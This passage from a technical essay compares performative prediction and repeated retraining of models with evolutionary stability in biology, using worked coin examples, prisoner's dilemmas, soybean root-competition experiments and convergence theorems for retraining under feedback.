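Here u is the probability that an offspring is a mutant, v is the variance of the mutational steps, and N(x) is the size of the resident population. More mutants, bigger steps and a larger population all speed up evolution. The factor of one half appears because half of the mutations go in the wrong direction and die out.

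Repeated gradient descent has the same form. It follows a downhill slope that is the selection gradient with losses in place of growth rates, and the step size η replaces the factors in front of g(x). A population's "step size" depends on N(x), so it can vary with the trait, but for a single trait this affects only the speed, not the direction or the stopping points.

For the coin, the selection gradient is 0.4 − 1.5θ. At θ = 0.2 it is 0.1, so one round of repeated gradient descent with η = 0.25 moves the model to 0.225. The gradient reaches zero at the stable model, 0.267. The downhill slope of the performative risk is 0.4 − θ, which reaches zero at the optimal model, 0.4. Between the two models, the selection gradient is negative and the downhill slope is positive, so selection would push θ down even though the performative risk falls as θ goes up.

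A selection gradient of zero does not guarantee an ESS. The trait could be at a minimum of invasion fitness, where mutants on both sides have an advantage. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe how populations can evolve towards such a point. A population that reaches it may split into two diverging types, a process known as evolutionary branching.

Retraining by gradient steps can converge to a similar point if the loss is not convex. Suppose the data have mean 2θ and the loss is zθ − ½θ². When model θ is deployed, the slope of the expected loss at θ is 2θ − θ = θ. With step size η = 0.25, each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to zero. The data then have mean zero, and the expected loss of a candidate θ' is −½θ'², so every other candidate has a lower expected loss than the deployed model. This cannot happen with a convex loss, because a point with zero slope is then the best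 fit.

Conversely, some strategies resist every nearby mutant, but a population that starts close to one can't reach it because the successful mutants are further away from it. Biologists call this a Garden of Eden configuration. For example, a coin with μ = 0 and ε = 1.5 has a stable model at θ = 0, but a forecaster who starts at 0.1 finds a best fit of 0.15 and so moves away from 0.

### Why fitness cannot define the optimum

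The literal counterpart of a performatively optimal model would be a type with the highest growth rate in the environment it creates. But every resident type has a growth rate of zero in its own environment, so all types that can sustain a population are equally good by this standard.

Since ρ(x | E(x)) is zero for every x, its slope is zero too. The slope is the sum of the trait's direct effect on growth, which is the selection gradient, and its indirect effect through the environment, so these two effects must cancel. When evolution proceeds in small steps, any advantage a mutant has while rare therefore disappears by the time its descendants are common. The geneticist Ronald Fisher wrote in 1930 that a "deterioration" of the environment offsets the progress of selection. Dieckmann and Ferrière add that Fisher does not seem to have recognized that the main cause is the changing make-up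 of the evolving population.

For the coin, the two parts do not cancel in general. The direct part is 0.4 − 1.5θ and the part from changing the coin is 0.5θ, which add up to 0.4 − θ. Performative risk can therefore rank the models, unlike growth rates, which cannot rank resident types.

Crowding often acts like the loss terms that retraining ignores. In the simplest models, it lowers every type's growth rate by the same amount. This does not affect which mutant wins, but it brings every resident's growth rate to zero. Biologists therefore need another measure, such as the average payoff from encounters, the seed yield or the number of individuals, to say that one resident population is better off than another.

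None of these has to be at its maximum at an ESS. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates two claims that biologists often run together. One is that selection leads to the highest average fitness in the population. The other is that each individual ends up with the best available trait given what the others do. Birch notes that when every individual is making its best response, average fitness is rarely at its maximum and is sometimes at its minimum. (The fitness in this debate is a measure such as expected offspring, which can differ between populations.)

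### A prisoner's dilemma with two different optima

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs, and their payoffs determine how fast their types multiply. The table gives the payoff to a rare individual of each type, depending on the residents it meets.

| Residents | Payoff to a cooperator | Payoff to a defector |
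|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 3 | 5 |
| Defectors | 0 | 1 |

The table works like the coin's table of decoupled risks, except that higher numbers are better. Defection is the ESS because its diagonal entry, 1, is the highest in its row. Universal cooperation has the highest entry on the diagonal, 3, but a rare defector among cooperators gets 5.

The replicator equation, which Skyrms describes as a simple model of differential reproduction, gives the path between the two. If a share q of the population cooperates, then

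dq/dt = q × (the average payoff to cooperators − the average payoff to everyone).

Cooperators get 3q on average and defectors get 1 + 4q, so defectors always get 1 + q more. Cooperation dies out from any starting point that includes some defectors. The population's average payoff, 1 + 3q − q², falls from 3 to 1 as q falls from 1 to 0.

Now subtract 4 from both payoffs against cooperators, as if cooperators carried a parasite that costs 4 to anyone who meets one.

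| Residents | Payoff to a cooperator | Payoff to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | −1 | 1 |
| Defectors | 0 | 1 |

Both types meet cooperators equally often, so both lose 4q on average. Defectors are still ahead by 1 + q, and the share of cooperators follows the same path as before. But the population's average payoff is now 1 − q − q², which rises from −1 to 1 as cooperation dies out. Universal defection is still the ESS, and it now also has the highest average payoff. Someone who recorded only the shares of the two types over time could not tell which game the population was playing, or whether selection was raising or lowering its average payoff.

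The amount 4q depends only on the resident population, just as H(θ), the added loss term in performative prediction, depends only on the deployed model. In both fields, adding such a term can turn the best outcome into the worst without altering the dynamics. (The match is exact for the continuous equation above. In the version with separate generations, each type's share is multiplied by its payoff divided by the average, so the subtraction changes the speed.)

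### Soybeans that share their soil

Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, tried to measure the gap between the stable outcome and the best one in real plants. In their model, a plant with root mass u, in soil where the total root mass is x, has a net gain of

(u/x) × H(x) − C(u).

H(x) is the total nutrients the roots take up, which levels off as x grows, and C(u) is the cost of the plant's own roots. A plant alone in its soil gains from an extra root only if the root raises total uptake, but a plant that shares soil also gains nutrients its neighbour would have taken. The best response of each plant that shares soil is therefore to grow more roots than would be best for the pair.

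In the experiment, soybean plants grew in a greenhouse either alone ("owners") or in pairs with twice the space and nutrients ("sharers"), so the amount per plant was the same. Sharers produced 85 percent more root mass than owners, while owners produced 30 percent more seed by weight. Owners had more pods per plant (8.70 against 7.66), more seeds per pod (1.87 against 1.72) and heavier seeds (0.205 grams against 0.195). The total mass of the plants did not differ, so sharers seem to have put into roots the mass that owners put into seeds.

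The plants adjusted their growth to their conditions during the experiment but did not evolve, so the ESS model predicts the adjustment only if past selection has shaped it. Ecologists have also argued for two decades about a weakness in the design. Each sharer had the same nutrients per plant as an owner, but its roots could spread through twice as much soil. If plants grow more root just because they have more room, the result might have nothing to do with competition.

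Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007), in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, grew pairs of oat plants in pots with a plastic partition, a mesh partition or none. Plants that competed for soil did as well as those that did not. The partitions held back root growth, apparently because substances released by the roots built up in the smaller space. When activated carbon absorbed these substances, plants behind partitions did better than plants with a root competitor. Semchenko and colleagues suggest that competitors may also place their roots inefficiently when they share a large volume.

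A later soybean experiment gave a different result. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, planted 24 pairs of soybeans in divided pots, with 4.5 litres of soil for each plant. The divider was either a plastic film that blocked everything or a fine mesh that stopped roots but let water and nutrients through, with half of the pots in each group. The two groups did not differ in root mass or seed mass. Chen and colleagues concluded that the larger soil volume could explain at least part of the original result. They cautioned that they had used a different variety of soybean, and that plants separated by mesh share much less than plants with tangled roots because nutrients move slowly through soil.

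Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, defends the original design. Two identical plants on either side of a mesh use up nutrients at the same rate, so nothing drives nutrients across it and the plants hardly compete for them. On this view, the mesh tests whether soybeans detect a neighbour, which is a separate question. Cabal also argues that critics misread the role of the owners, which is to provide an estimate of the best root density for a given amount of soil. Any pair that exceeds that density is wasting effort. In Cabal's reconstruction of the model, with the same amount of soil per plant, the net gain per plant is 0.340 for owners, 0.233 for pairs that share and 0.203 when ten plants share.

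The dispute is hard to settle because a plant grown alone cannot match a sharer in space, nutrient concentration and nutrients per plant all at once. If it gets the sharer's two pots at the same concentration, it has twice the nutrients per plant. Giving it the same nutrients per plant in those two pots halves the concentration. The model's logic does not depend on how the dispute ends, but the interpretation of the 23 percent figure does. That figure is a measured difference between two ways of growing soybeans, and competition may account for only part of it.

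### Optimizing selection and extinction

In the prisoner's dilemma and the soybean model, selection lowers a measure of the population's success because individuals gain at one another's expense. Selection can harm the population even when it maximizes some fixed function of the trait. Such functions exist only under restrictive conditions, but they are common in textbook models.

Dieckmann and Ferrière give a mild case, a population whose density N changes each generation to

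r × N × exp(−αN).

Here r is the growth rate when the population is sparse and α is the strength of crowding. A mutant invades if and only if it has a higher r, so selection maximizes r. The average density is ln(r)/α, which rises with r. With α = 1, raising r from 5 to 20 raises the average from 1.6 to 3.0. But at r = 5 the density settles at a constant value, while at r = 20 it fluctuates and can drop as low as 0.09. Chance events can easily wipe out a small population, so the risk of extinction rises along with the average density.

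Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, built two models in which selection drives the population all the way to extinction. One of them modifies the equation above so that sparse populations also do badly, for instance because mates are hard to find. The density in the next generation is

s × N² × exp(−kN),

where s is the inherited growth rate and k is the strength of crowding. A mutant with a higher s has more offspring than the residents at every density, so it always invades, and s can only increase. With k = 1, the population persists until s reaches about 19.63 and then dies out.

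At s = 20, a density of 2 jumps to 10.8 in the next generation, and crowding then cuts it to 0.047. Below about 0.053, individuals are too sparse to replace themselves, so the density falls to 0.041, then 0.033, and on towards zero. Each mutant spread because it had a higher growth rate under all conditions, not because it harmed the others more than itself. The higher growth rates made the population's swings more violent, until one drove it extinct.

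In their other model, consumers feed on a living resource, as predators feed on prey. Consumers that harvest more intensively always displace the rest. If the consumers do not otherwise interfere with one another, selection maximizes harvesting intensity until the resource collapses and the consumers die out. In both models, fluctuations grow before the extinction, but there is no steady decline to serve as a warning.

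These are mathematical results, and Parvinen and Dieckmann say that the fossil record makes it difficult to tell how often species have died out in this way. They also point out that selection could stop before the threshold if a higher growth rate or a more intensive harvest had disadvantages. Still, the models show that selection can maximize something without being good for the population. Likewise, if a deployer finds a fixed quantity that improves in every round of retraining, that quantity may have no connection with the performative risk or with anything else the deployer cares about.

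Extinction has no counterpart in the basic theory of performative prediction, where every model induces a data distribution. A real lender that charged too much could lose all its applicants and have nothing to retrain on.

### Where the analogy fails

The definitions of stability match, but the processes that lead to it differ. A trainer who finds the exact best fit can jump from any model to any other. Mutation mostly produces small changes, so a population can stop at a type that beats its near neighbours even though a very different type could invade. Biologists sometimes count such a type as a local ESS, while a performatively stable model has to do at least as well as every candidate. Repeated gradient descent is closer to evolution because it also moves in small steps, but it calculates the direction of improvement, whereas a population produces mutants at random and loses most of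 them. Many species also reproduce sexually, which complicates the path further by mixing the genes of two parents. Gyllenberg and colleagues first set out the theory for clonal reproduction, which is more like copying a model's parameters. They add that many of its results carry over almost unchanged to sexual species.

Populations can also stay mixed. In the game of hawks and doves that Skyrms uses to introduce the ESS, a hawk gets 3 against a dove and 0 against another hawk, while a dove gets 2 against a dove and 1 against a hawk. Each type can invade a population of the other, so neither is an ESS. Under the replicator equation, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, where both get 1.5 on average. A deployer who usually runs one model at a time can't settle on a mixture like this. If "hawk" and "dove" were the only two models, retraining to the best response would switch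 between them forever.

Some populations keep cycling even with a mixture of strategies. Male side-blotched lizards in California have three mating strategies: guarding large territories, guarding mates and sneaking. Each does well when one of the others is common, as in rock-paper-scissors. Skyrms reports that field studies have confirmed the cycles.

The most important difference is that a designer can aim for the optimum, whereas natural selection cannot hold a population at a state that mutants can invade, however good that state would be for everyone. A plant breeder can, and *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* draws this contrast for crops. It describes root growth in response to neighbours as a "selfish" response that can benefit the individual plant and reduce the yield of the field. Breeders want a high yield from the whole field, so they can favour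 plants that compete less, such as shorter varieties, and sow only those. A deployer does the same by keeping the coin's optimal model at θ = 0.4, even though 0.3 fits the resulting data better.

A designer can also change the comparison that decides which type wins. Skyrms stresses that the usual test for an ESS assumes random pairing. If a mutant cooperator in a population of defectors instead meets its own type with probability r and a defector otherwise, it gets 3r on average in the original prisoner's dilemma. The defectors get 1, so cooperators can invade once r is above one third. If cooperators meet only each other, the test compares the two diagonal payoffs, 3 and 1. A deployer can do the same by running a candidate model on a separate group of people, if the group's behaviour depends only on the model it faces. The candidate then produces its own data, and the trial compares the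 performative risks of the two models.

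## When retraining converges

Suppose two forecasters retrain on separate copies of the coin, one starting at θ = 0 and the other at θ = 0.5. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ, so after one round they are at 0.2 and 0.325, and the gap between them has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125. Each round divides the gap by four, and both forecasters converge to the stable model, 0.267, wherever they start.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges whenever three conditions hold. They assumed a single deployer and data that depend only on the model currently in use.

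- The loss is γ-strongly convex. For every record, its slope rises by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth. Its slope changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit change in the record z.
- The distribution map has a finite sensitivity ε, the limit on how far the data move per unit change in the model.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting model. After t rounds, the remaining distance satisfies

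‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, which means that the distance falls by at least a fixed proportion in every round.

The factor εβ/γ combines three effects. Deploying a different model moves the data (ε), the new data change the slope of the loss (β), and the curvature of the loss limits how far the best fit moves in response (γ). For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor equals ε, which is 0.25. Starting from 0.2, the distance to the stable model falls from 0.0667 to 0.0167, 0.0042 and 0.0010 over the first three rounds.

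### Why retraining brings models closer together

The proof starts with any two models θ and θ' that are a distance d apart. Retraining would next deploy G(θ) and G(θ'), the best fits to the data that θ and θ' respectively produce.

1. On the data from θ', the expected loss has zero slope at G(θ'), because G(θ') is the best fit to those data.
2. The data from θ are at most εd away from the data from θ', and moving a record by one unit changes the slope by at most β. So on the data from θ, the slope at G(θ') is at most βεd.
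3. On the data from θ, the slope is zero at G(θ) and rises by at least γ per unit of distance from it. A model where the slope is at most βεd therefore lies within βεd/γ of G(θ).

Retraining has turned a distance of d into one of at most (εβ/γ)d. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope there need not be zero, but a slightly longer argument gives the same bound.)

When a model is retrained repeatedly, this means that each change is at most εβ/γ times the previous one. If that factor is below 1, the changes add up to a finite total, so the sequence of models converges to a limit. Retraining leaves this limit unchanged, so it is stable. There cannot be a second stable model, because retraining would have to leave the distance between the two unchanged and also shrink it. This last part of the proof is a standard result called the Banach fixed-point theorem.

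The factor limits the size of each change but not its direction. Suppose forecasts weaken the coin's lean, so that it is 0.2 − 0.25θ. Retraining from 0.2 gives 0.15, 0.1625 and 0.1594. The models alternate between the two sides of the stable model, 0.16, but their distance from it still shrinks by a factor of four each round.

Convergence becomes slow as the factor approaches 1. By the theorem, getting within a distance δ takes at most ln(starting distance/δ)/(1 − εβ/γ) rounds. For the coin, starting at 0.2 with δ = 0.001, this bound is 6 rounds, although 4 are enough. With a factor of 0.99 and the same starting distance and δ, the bound would be 420. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) constructed a problem in which the distance falls no faster than this factor, proving that the same assumptions can't guarantee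 a better one.

### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. In one example, the loss is βyθ, where β is positive, the permitted models θ run from −1 to 1, and the outcome y always equals εθ. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the deployed model is 0.1. The outcome is then 0.0001, so the loss is a straight line that rises slightly with θ, and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the line slopes down and the best fit becomes 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although 0 is a stable model. Weaker feedback flattens the line but doesn't change which end is lower, so the alternation continues.

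Their example without smoothness uses the loss C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², which has a kink where yθ = −1. If C is large enough, the best fit is at the kink. The outcome is again εθ, and a small change in the outcome can move the kink a long way. With ε = 0.1, deploying θ = 2 gives an outcome of 0.2 and puts the kink at θ = −5. Deploying θ = −5 gives an outcome of −0.5 and puts the kink back at θ = 2, so retraining alternates between 2 and −5.

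An example with squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, where θ is the deployed model, shows what happens when ε is too large. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two starting models by exactly ε. At ε = 1, each round adds 1 to the model, so no stable model exists. At ε = 1.5, there is a stable model at −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and then 4.75, which is further from −2 each time.

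A response that jumps has no finite sensitivity, because two almost identical models can produce very different data. For example, if the outcome drops from 1 to 0 at a forecast of one half, there is no stable model. Such jumps are common when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and cites data from Wisconsin public schools that show a jump in actual graduation at that threshold.

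### A simulation with loan applicants

Retraining may still converge when a problem violates the conditions. Perdomo and colleagues found this in their simulation of a bank that repeatedly refitted a logistic regression to predict default, starting from real records of 18,357 people, 45 percent of whom had defaulted. Applicants responded to each model by shifting three of their ten features by ε times the model's weights. These features were the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. The shifts did not change whether applicants defaulted.

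Full retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. In a separate run with only two features, both open to manipulation, the models converged close to the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

The theorem covered very few of these results. The regularization term, a penalty on large weights, gave the loss a guaranteed curvature of γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the guarantee applied only to ε below about 0.027. Since the features had a standard deviation of 1, an ε in that range means an applicant could shift a feature by less than 3 percent of a standard deviation per unit of weight. Only one of the tested values, 0.01, was this small. For repeated gradient descent, none of the tested values met the theorem's condition, but the method still converged for small ε.

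One likely reason is that the theorem requires the loss to be curved on every record, and with a logistic loss only the penalty guarantees that. The loss averaged over many different applicants can have much more curvature. Lee and Zrnic note that the convergence proof still holds if the expected loss has the required curvature, even if the loss on individual records does not.

The simulation shows that the theorem's limit can be far too cautious. But it is weak evidence about real banks, because only the starting records were real and the researchers chose the formula for how applicants responded.

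### Small steps instead of full retraining

Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar theorem for repeated gradient descent, with a stricter limit on the feedback:

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)), where the step size η is at most 2/(β + γ).

For the coin with η = 0.25, the limit on ε is 0.286, so ε = 0.25 is just within it. The theorem guarantees only that the distance to the stable model falls by at least 3 percent per round. Here it falls by 37.5 percent per round, as the forecaster moves from 0.2 to 0.225, 0.241 and 0.250. With full retraining, it falls by 75 percent per round.

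Even with tiny steps, this theorem needs ε to be below γ/(β + γ). For the coin, that threshold is 0.5, while full retraining only needs ε to be below 1. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether this gap was real or came from their method of proof. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* reports that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, and later Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, showed that gradient steps converge whenever εβ/γ is below 1, so the gap came from the proof. When two models are a distance d apart, curvature brings them together at a rate of at least γd, while the feedback moves them apart at a rate of at most εβd. If the first rate is larger, small enough steps bring the models closer.

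In some problems, gradient steps converge where full retraining does not. Suppose the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ, so that forecasts strongly defeat themselves, and the loss is squared. The stable model is 0.4. Full retraining from 0 goes to 1, −0.5 and 1.75, overshooting by more each time. Gradient steps with η = 0.1 go to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, halving the distance in each round. Small steps also fix the linear example, where they lead to 0 instead of flipping between the two ends. But they do not help if the outcome is 1 + 1.5θ, because each step then goes away from the stable model, and a smaller step only makes the departure slower. (With more than one parameter, the models can also spiral.)

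A deployer can also choose how often to release an updated model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two schedules that researchers have studied. Greedy deployment releases a new model after every gradient step, while lazy deployment takes several steps on the same data before each release. The more steps a lazy deployer takes between releases, the closer the procedure comes to full retraining, including in its tendency to overshoot.

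### Limited data

A real deployer refits to a sample, so each new model misses the exact best fit. If the error is at most e in every round and the factor is r = εβ/γ, each model's distance from the stable model is at most r times the previous model's distance, plus e. In the long run, the models stay within e/(1 − r) of the stable one. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves this bound for several learners retraining at once, and a single learner is the simplest case. For the coin, errors of up to 0.01 leave the forecaster within about 0.013 of the stable model. With a factor of 0.9, the same errors could leave it 0.1 away.

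Perdomo and colleagues calculated how much data is enough to get within a chosen distance δ of the stable model and stay there. Their result requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the usual limit. While the model is further than δ from the stable one, a large enough sample keeps the sampling error smaller than the effect of the feedback, so together they at most double the contraction factor. The sample required in each round is proportional to 1/(εδ)ᵐ, apart from a logarithmic term, where m is the number of values in a record. With ten features and one outcome, m is 11, so halving δ multiplies the required sample by 2,048.

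More recent results avoid this growth. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) divides n records among many rounds of retraining, discards the early models and averages the later ones. Averaging helps because the sampling errors of different rounds partly cancel. Under the paper's assumptions about fitting error, the average is within roughly 1/((1 − r)√n) of the stable predictor, ignoring logarithmic terms. With 10,000 records and r = 0.25, the method discards the models from the first 7 rounds and averages those from about 7 more, using 666 records per round.

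Another approach makes each refit more cautious. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* fits the model to the worst distribution within some distance of the sample. If the deployer solves that problem exactly, retraining converges at a linear rate to a model that is stable for the cautious loss, but not necessarily for the original one. If the deployer solves it approximately, retraining reaches a neighbourhood of that model.

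### Neural networks

The theorem rarely applies to neural networks, because the loss is not convex in their parameters. But the loss is often convex in the network's predictions. Squared error, for example, curves upwards by the same amount everywhere as the prediction changes. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measured the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. This is also closer to how feedback works, since a loan applicant responds to a forecast or an interest rate, not to the network's weights.

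In exchange, they needed a stronger assumption about the data, with the χ² divergence replacing earth mover's distance. The χ² divergence compares how likely each record is under two distributions, and it is infinite if one of them produces records that the other cannot. They showed by example that earth mover's distance is not enough, because retraining can then alternate between two models even when the feedback is weak.

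Their theorem shows that retraining converges to a single set of stable predictions if the feedback is weak enough and any weighted average of two available prediction rules is also available. Neural networks of fixed size usually don't meet the averaging condition. For them, the theorem halves the limit on feedback strength and guarantees only that the predictions come close to the stable ones. The remaining error depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal rule.

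Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on the credit data with a small two-layer network. A simulated bank rejected each applicant with a probability equal to the prediction plus a constant δ, and rejected applicants replaced their easily changed features with those of another applicant chosen at random. The theorem guarantees convergence for networks if δ is above 0.67. The experiments used δ values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the models converged at the two values above this threshold.

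The cases where convergence is guaranteed are unusual, though. At δ = 0.7, the bank rejects at least 70 percent of applicants whatever the network predicts. The feedback is weak because nearly everyone reshuffles their features under any model, so changing the model makes little difference.

If the loss is not convex in the predictions either, or a deployer follows gradients in the parameters, the available results are weaker. In *SPRINT-SVRG*, Xie and Zhu (2025) developed a gradient method that reduces the noise from random samples. Its error falls in proportion to 1/T over T steps, compared with 1/√T for an earlier method, and the neighbourhood it reaches does not grow with the amount of noise. But the method is designed to find a model at which the loss on the data it induces has zero slope, and such a model need not be the best fit to that data and could even be the worst.

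### Training on older data

So far, each model has been trained only on the latest data, but many deployers keep their old records. Khorsandi and colleagues studied retraining on combinations of past datasets. In a version of the neural network setting, they proved that averaging the last two datasets guarantees convergence for a factor of up to about 1.155, whereas retraining on the latest data alone can fail above 1. The gain is limited, because under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, there are problems in which no combination of past datasets can do better than half the factor εβ/γ.

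Whether old data help depends on the direction of the feedback. When the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ, retraining on the latest data overshoots the stable value, 0.4, by more each time. Retraining on the last two rounds together converges to 0.4 because their errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. For the coin, old data slow convergence because the older tosses come from models further from the stable one, and their errors have the same sign as those in the newer tosses. Retraining on the last two rounds gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.256, 0.263, while retraining on the latest tosses alone gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656.

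Khorsandi and colleagues also repeated the credit simulation in which rejected applicants swap features. They measured how much each model's loss changed after the applicants responded. Using two datasets instead of one cut this change almost in half, especially in the early rounds. Adding more past datasets reduced it further, but by less and less, while memory use and time per round grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

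Data that no model influenced also weaken the feedback. In the mixed setting of Lee and Zrnic, where a share α of the data comes from outside, the factor is (1 − α)εβ/γ. If half the data come from outside, retraining can converge with twice as much feedback. If the outside data change over time, the stable model moves and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic proved that the total extra loss from lagging behind is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model travels.

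### Strong feedback

When εβ/γ is above 1, there is probably no efficient procedure, retraining or otherwise, that finds a stable model in every problem. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists do not expect a fast algorithm for that. The result holds even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, the loss is quadratic, and the data shift in proportion to the parameters. However, it applies to the worst case with many parameters. With one parameter and a known linear response, the stable model can be found with one line of algebra.

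A deployer can avoid this obstacle by using more than one model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* considers a deployer who draws a model at random from a collection for each prediction. The collection is stable if no single model would have had a lower expected loss on the pooled data that the collection produces. The deployer can find a stable collection by retraining on all past data each round and keeping every model. If the loss is strongly convex with bounded slopes, the possible improvement from switching to a single model shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/T over T rounds. This result requires no assumption about how the data respond to the models.

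In the threshold example, a forecaster who starts at 1 and then always forecasts the average of all past outcomes produces the sequence 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43. About half the outcomes are 0 and the rest are 1, so the forecasts approach one half, the best single forecast for the pooled data. None of the forecasts comes true, but a forecaster looking back over the whole record would find almost nothing to improve.

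This method may take many deployments, which can be scarcer than data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of records a day but can release only a few dozen models a year. For convex losses, its procedure reaches an error of δ with a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters times log(1/δ), whereas the earlier method needed a number that grows like a power of 1/δ. If εβ/γ is at most 1 and the other conditions hold, the deployer can then average the parameters of all the models in the collection to get a single, approximately stable model. When εβ/γ is exactly 1, the range of models must also be bounded.

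Another option is to penalize large predictions. Hardt analysed squared loss plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. The penalty divides each retrained prediction by 1 + δ, so retraining converges under positive feedback of any strength if δ is large enough. With an outcome of 1 + 1.5θ and δ = 1, retraining replaces θ with 0.5 + 0.75θ and converges to 2.

However, θ = 2 is not stable under the original loss, because the outcome there is 4, twice the forecast. The stable model under that loss is −2. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can remove the meaningful stable points altogether. Hardt defends the result on the grounds that it keeps the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a platform that promotes whatever it predicts people will watch. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, the penalized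 predictions are all too small by the same proportion but still rank the videos by quality. The ranking can be wrong if the strength varies between videos.

### Checking convergence from deployment logs

Hardt showed that if each retrained prediction is a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of the previous one, two consecutive updates are enough to find the strength of the feedback. A deployer with records of past models can use this as a rough check.

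1. Choose a fixed set of test cases and record what each deployed model predicts for them. Predictions are easier to compare than parameters, since two neural networks with different weights can make the same predictions.
2. Calculate the change in predictions from each model to the next, and divide the size of each change by the size of the one before. Note whether successive changes have the same direction or opposite ones.
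3. Estimate the noise by fitting two models to random halves of one round's data. If these differ by about as much as successive deployments do, the ratios are not informative.
4. If the ratio r stays steady and below 1 over several rounds, and the changes keep the same direction, estimate the distance still to go as the last change times r/(1 − r).
5. Compare the deployed model with the best fit to its own latest data. The difference in loss should approach zero.

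For the coin, the logged values are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625. They change by 0.05 and then 0.0125, so r is 0.25. The estimated remaining distance is 0.0125 × 0.25/0.75, or about 0.004. Adding this to 0.2625 gives 0.267, so two rounds of retraining are enough to estimate the stable model.

The deployer can't tell from the log why the models changed. A coin unaffected by forecasts, whose lean happened to be 0.25 in the first round and 0.2625 in the second, would produce the same three models. Outside drift can also hide convergence. If the coin's μ rises by 0.01 per round, the changes settle at about 0.013 and the ratio approaches 1, as if feedback were very strong, although ε is still 0.25. Hardt shows that when the environment changes over time, the ratio doesn't isolate the feedback unless the deployer knows something about how the environment changes.

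The log also covers only the models the deployer has run. A bank whose forecasts have stayed between 8 and 10 percent may see steady ratios well below 1, even if its lending staff refuse every applicant with a forecast above 12 percent. Its records contain no sign of the jump that would follow if a recession pushed the next forecast above 12 percent.

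## Memory, several learners and feedback in practice

The convergence results assume that the data depend only on the current model, that there is only one deployer, and that it sees every outcome. These assumptions rarely hold for a bank, because its borrowers may still be reacting to last year's rates, rival banks lend to the same people, and nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

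### Data that respond slowly

Suppose the coin takes time to respond, and each round its lean moves only halfway from its last value towards 0.2 + 0.25θ. A forecaster who deploys θ = 0.2, fitted to old tosses, now sees a lean of 0.225 instead of 0.25. Retraining every round gives 0.225, 0.241 and 0.250, and still converges to 0.267. Repeated gradient descent with η = 0.25 produced the same numbers on the coin without memory, because here a slow response has the same effect as a small step.

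Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, worked out the general theory. They replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the last round's distribution and the current model and returns the new distribution:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

Because the data may keep changing while the model stays the same, stability is now a property of a pair, a distribution d_S and a model θ_S. Deploying θ_S must leave d_S unchanged, and θ_S must be the best fit to d_S. Brown and colleagues judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss on the distribution the data approach if the deployer never changes the model.

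The data do not always approach anything. If each outcome is 1 minus the last one, whatever the model, the outcomes can alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. In the deployer's logs, this would appear as alternation under a fixed model, which no amount of retraining could have caused. Brown and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the data respond only weakly both to their own past and to the model. Let ε be a limit on both responses. Retraining every round then converges if

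ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

With squared loss, β equals γ, so ε has to be below one half. For data without memory, Perdomo and colleagues' theorem allows any ε below 1. Brown and colleagues show that the stricter limit is necessary with an example in which the outcome equals 1 + ε × (the last outcome) + εθ. Retraining sets θ to the last outcome, so the two ε terms add up and each change in the model is 2ε times the one before. At ε = 0.6, the changes grow by 20 percent per round.

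A deployer could instead wait for the data to settle before each retraining. For the slow coin, this takes fewer retrainings but more time. After eight rounds, a forecaster who retrains every round is 0.002 from the stable model, while one who retrains every four rounds has retrained only twice and is 0.006 away.

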